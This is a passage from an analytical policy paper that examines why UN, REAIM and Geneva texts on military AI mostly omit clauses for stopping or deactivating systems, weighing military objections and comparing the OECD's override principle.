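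But the preambles list safeguards and dangers, and could have included one more safeguard. The explanation also doesn't fit the nuclear resolution, in which the Assembly "demands" human control, or the Pathways to Action, whose stated purpose is to put principles into practice.

The Assembly leaves the subject of autonomous weapons to the Geneva experts, who do not deal with decision-support software, and has arranged only informal exchanges on military AI in general. This also means no UN body has the task of drafting a rule on how to stop a faulty targeting program.

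The way governments worked at the summits may have mattered as much as the purpose. Teeratanabodee criticised the drafting of the Call to Action because companies and civil society groups took no part, although engineers could have advised on what was feasible. An engineer might have pointed out that an abort function costs much less to include early than to add later.

### Military objections to a stop link

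Armed forces have practical reasons to be wary of a rule that somebody must always be able to stop a system. Enemy jamming, mountains or a broken antenna can cut a drone's radio link, so its designer has to decide what it does without a signal. If it shuts down, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, but if it carries on, nobody can stop it. One answer is to vary the default by task, so that a drone without a link may keep flying and taking pictures but may not begin a new attack.

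That answer has a real military drawback. In Ukraine, jamming is a main reason for giving drones the ability to finish an attack without an operator, so the link to the operator tends to be missing where autonomy is most useful. Even a rule that combined a stop command with a timer for lost links would leave some drones that nobody could recall, though they would have fewer chances to do harm.

An enemy that captured the codes could also send false commands and switch off a fleet. Engineers can reduce this risk by encrypting the commands and giving each drone its own code, so that capturing one drone does not expose the rest. A false stop order, which wastes a mission, is also less serious than a false attack order, which could kill people. If a drone already takes new targets by radio, a stop command adds little risk. The objection is much stronger for a weapon designed to fly without a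 receiver, because adding one gives the enemy a radio link to attack.

Some munitions, such as artillery shells, cannot be recalled with ordinary equipment, but a stop rule can apply to whatever launches them. If faulty software sends a gun the coordinates of a clinic and the crew plans to fire ten rounds, someone who notices after the third can still stop the other seven.

The most serious objection is that stopping a defensive system can get people killed. In 2018 the United States told the Geneva group that less human involvement may sometimes be better. It cited systems such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that destroys incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. A nervous officer who shuts it down during an attack could lose the ship.

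Suppose an air-defence battery is about to fire at an aircraft that is either a hostile bomber or an airliner. If it is a bomber, holding fire will lead to 20 deaths at the base. If it is an airliner, firing will kill 150 passengers. Let *p* be the probability that it is an airliner. Counting only those deaths, and assuming that neither side misses, holding fire saves more lives on average than firing when 150*p* is greater than 20(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above about 12 per cent, and fewer when *p* is below that.

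The example supports giving the officer a choice, not an automatic shutdown whenever something looks odd. It also shows why disengaging and deactivating need separate controls. An officer who can call off fire at one aircraft keeps the battery ready for the next missile, which is much less risky than turning everything off. Leaving a defensive system running can also be deadly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

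Speed is also a problem in cyber defence, where Crootof warns that requiring timely human approval for every action would be a dangerous impediment. She is right, but a stop function does not require such approval. A technician can let software block thousands of attacks a second and still disconnect it if it starts blocking a hospital's traffic.

Holland Michel also worries that soldiers may never use the switch. He writes that control cannot consist of "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch", and he wants operators to be attentive and aware of their own fatigue and biases. He suggests interfaces that make users think before they approve an attack, for example by checking other sources for civilians nearby. That step should apply only to approval, so that operators can still stop an attack quickly.

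Together, the objections justify qualifiers such as "appropriate" and "where feasible", but they are a less convincing reason for leaving out stop wording altogether. The practical difficulties that Finland and Singapore raised on the record were arguments against constant connection or control. The United States operates many of the systems in question and said in 2023 that it had already committed itself to the practices in its own guideline.

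### Great powers and the fear of constraint

At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. In the textbook version, each side does better by refusing limits whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both accepted them. Opinio Juris found that officials at The Hague also believed there was an AI race.

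The dilemma applies less to an off switch than to a ban on a useful weapon, because much of the switch's benefit goes to the army that has it. A commander whose drones turn towards her own troops wants to stop them whatever the enemy has built. The switch adds expense, weight and some exposure to jamming, but for most systems it is probably worth it. Armed forces may therefore install off switches willingly while their governments resist an international clause on them, because it would let other states judge their equipment.

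Russia and the United States have both objected on the record to binding rules and new forums. Russia accepted deactivation in principle but wanted each state to choose its own methods. The United States has long preferred non-binding guidance. At The Hague in 2023, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins described the US approach as "responsible speed", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. By 2025 the United States was voting against even a short series of informal talks.

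Their influence on the wording is harder to show. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the Pathways to Action, so if they had been the obstacle, the remaining governments could have added a stop clause. The drafters may have kept the text mild in the hope that both would sign, and it may have been too late to strengthen it once they refused. But that does not explain why the General Assembly did not pass a stop clause, since a large majority there could have done so over American and Russian opposition. China's 2022 paper listed the impossibility of termination among the features of an unacceptable weapon, so China is unlikely to have opposed the idea itself.

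### The OECD's override clause

The OECD's text shows that dozens of governments can agree on a general statement about AI that still specifies what should happen when a system goes wrong. Principle 1.4(b) calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", so that a system that behaves in undesired ways or might cause undue harm can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed".

"Overridden" is functionally equivalent to wording about stopping a system. The conditions are broader than the Declaration's "unintended behavior", because a system can risk undue harm while doing what its designers intended. "Decommissioned" adds little, as in the Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI. The clause does not require a person to do the overriding, although the OECD's summary of the revision mentions "human interaction". Like the REAIM texts, the Recommendation is not legally binding, but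 the OECD describes Recommendations as political commitments that governments should do their best to implement.

The clause was not in the 2019 version. OECD (2024), a report to the organisation's ministers, proposed it because of discussions about humans losing control of AI, especially at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The report's conclusion on the principle mentions only a need to "retire" harmful systems, which could have reduced the proposal to decommissioning, much as the UN's 2025 summary dropped Spain's wording on deactivation. But the ministers adopted the fuller version. In the Pathways to Action, governments started from the same worry about "loss of control" but offered no comparable remedy.

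At least 31 of the 45 states that Spain's Foreign Ministry lists as endorsing the Pathways to Action have also adhered to the OECD Recommendation. Most endorsers have therefore accepted an override clause for AI in general, but did not put one in their text on military AI. By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other states, including Brazil, Egypt and Singapore, had adhered to the Recommendation. OECD (2024) gave a total of 47 with the European Union, and the OECD's overview page still gives that number. It is probably out of date, because *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (Saudi Gazette, 2025) reports that Saudi Arabia joined in June 2025.

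The comparison with the OECD text has limits. Unlike a bank's lending program, a military system may be jammed, and a ship without its air defences may sink, while a bank that switches off its program for a day loses some business. Agreement was also easier at the OECD because China, Russia and India were not among the adherents in its 2023 list. Governments sent different officials too. The OECD's digital policy committee prepared the text, and a defence ministry may see an off switch differently from officials who deal with consumer software.

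The OECD also had a better process for adding detail. Its members had ordered a review within five years, and a permanent committee with a secretariat sent governments a questionnaire and proposed changes. REAIM has had a different host for each summit, and RSIS complained in 2025 that the Blueprint had no institutional structure for carrying it out. A permanent staff is more likely than a new host to notice that a text includes a danger but no remedy.

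### Which explanations hold up

The strongest pattern in these cases is that stop wording lasted when an early draft included it. The American declaration had such wording from the start, and the OECD's 2024 revision began with a proposal for an override clause. Both survived negotiation, one in a weaker form. In Geneva, the wording was in the Chair's draft by July 2024 and was still there, also weaker, at the end of 2025. The sponsors of the 2024 Assembly resolution left it out of their October draft, and no government got it added before the vote. Diplomats negotiate over the text they are given, so a government that would have accepted a clause may never ask for it.

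Except for the nuclear resolution, the purpose of the General Assembly resolutions is the best-supported explanation for why their sponsors started without wording on stopping military AI. Useful vagueness is the next best-supported explanation. The Geneva transcripts document it, and it explains why all the forums refer to human control without defining it, but not why they lack a separate clause on stopping. The number of states and the military objections mainly explain why stop clauses become weaker during negotiation. Great-power rivalry explains votes and signatures better than it explains wording. Breadth of scope is the weakest explanation, since the two broadest texts in the comparison both mention a way to intervene.

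The explanation is least certain for the summit texts. If Spain's first draft of the Pathways to Action had a deactivation clause, some government must have objected to it, and the fear of constraint would deserve more weight as an explanation. If the draft had no such clause, it is more likely that Spain built on the two earlier REAIM texts, which also lacked one, and nobody thought to add it.
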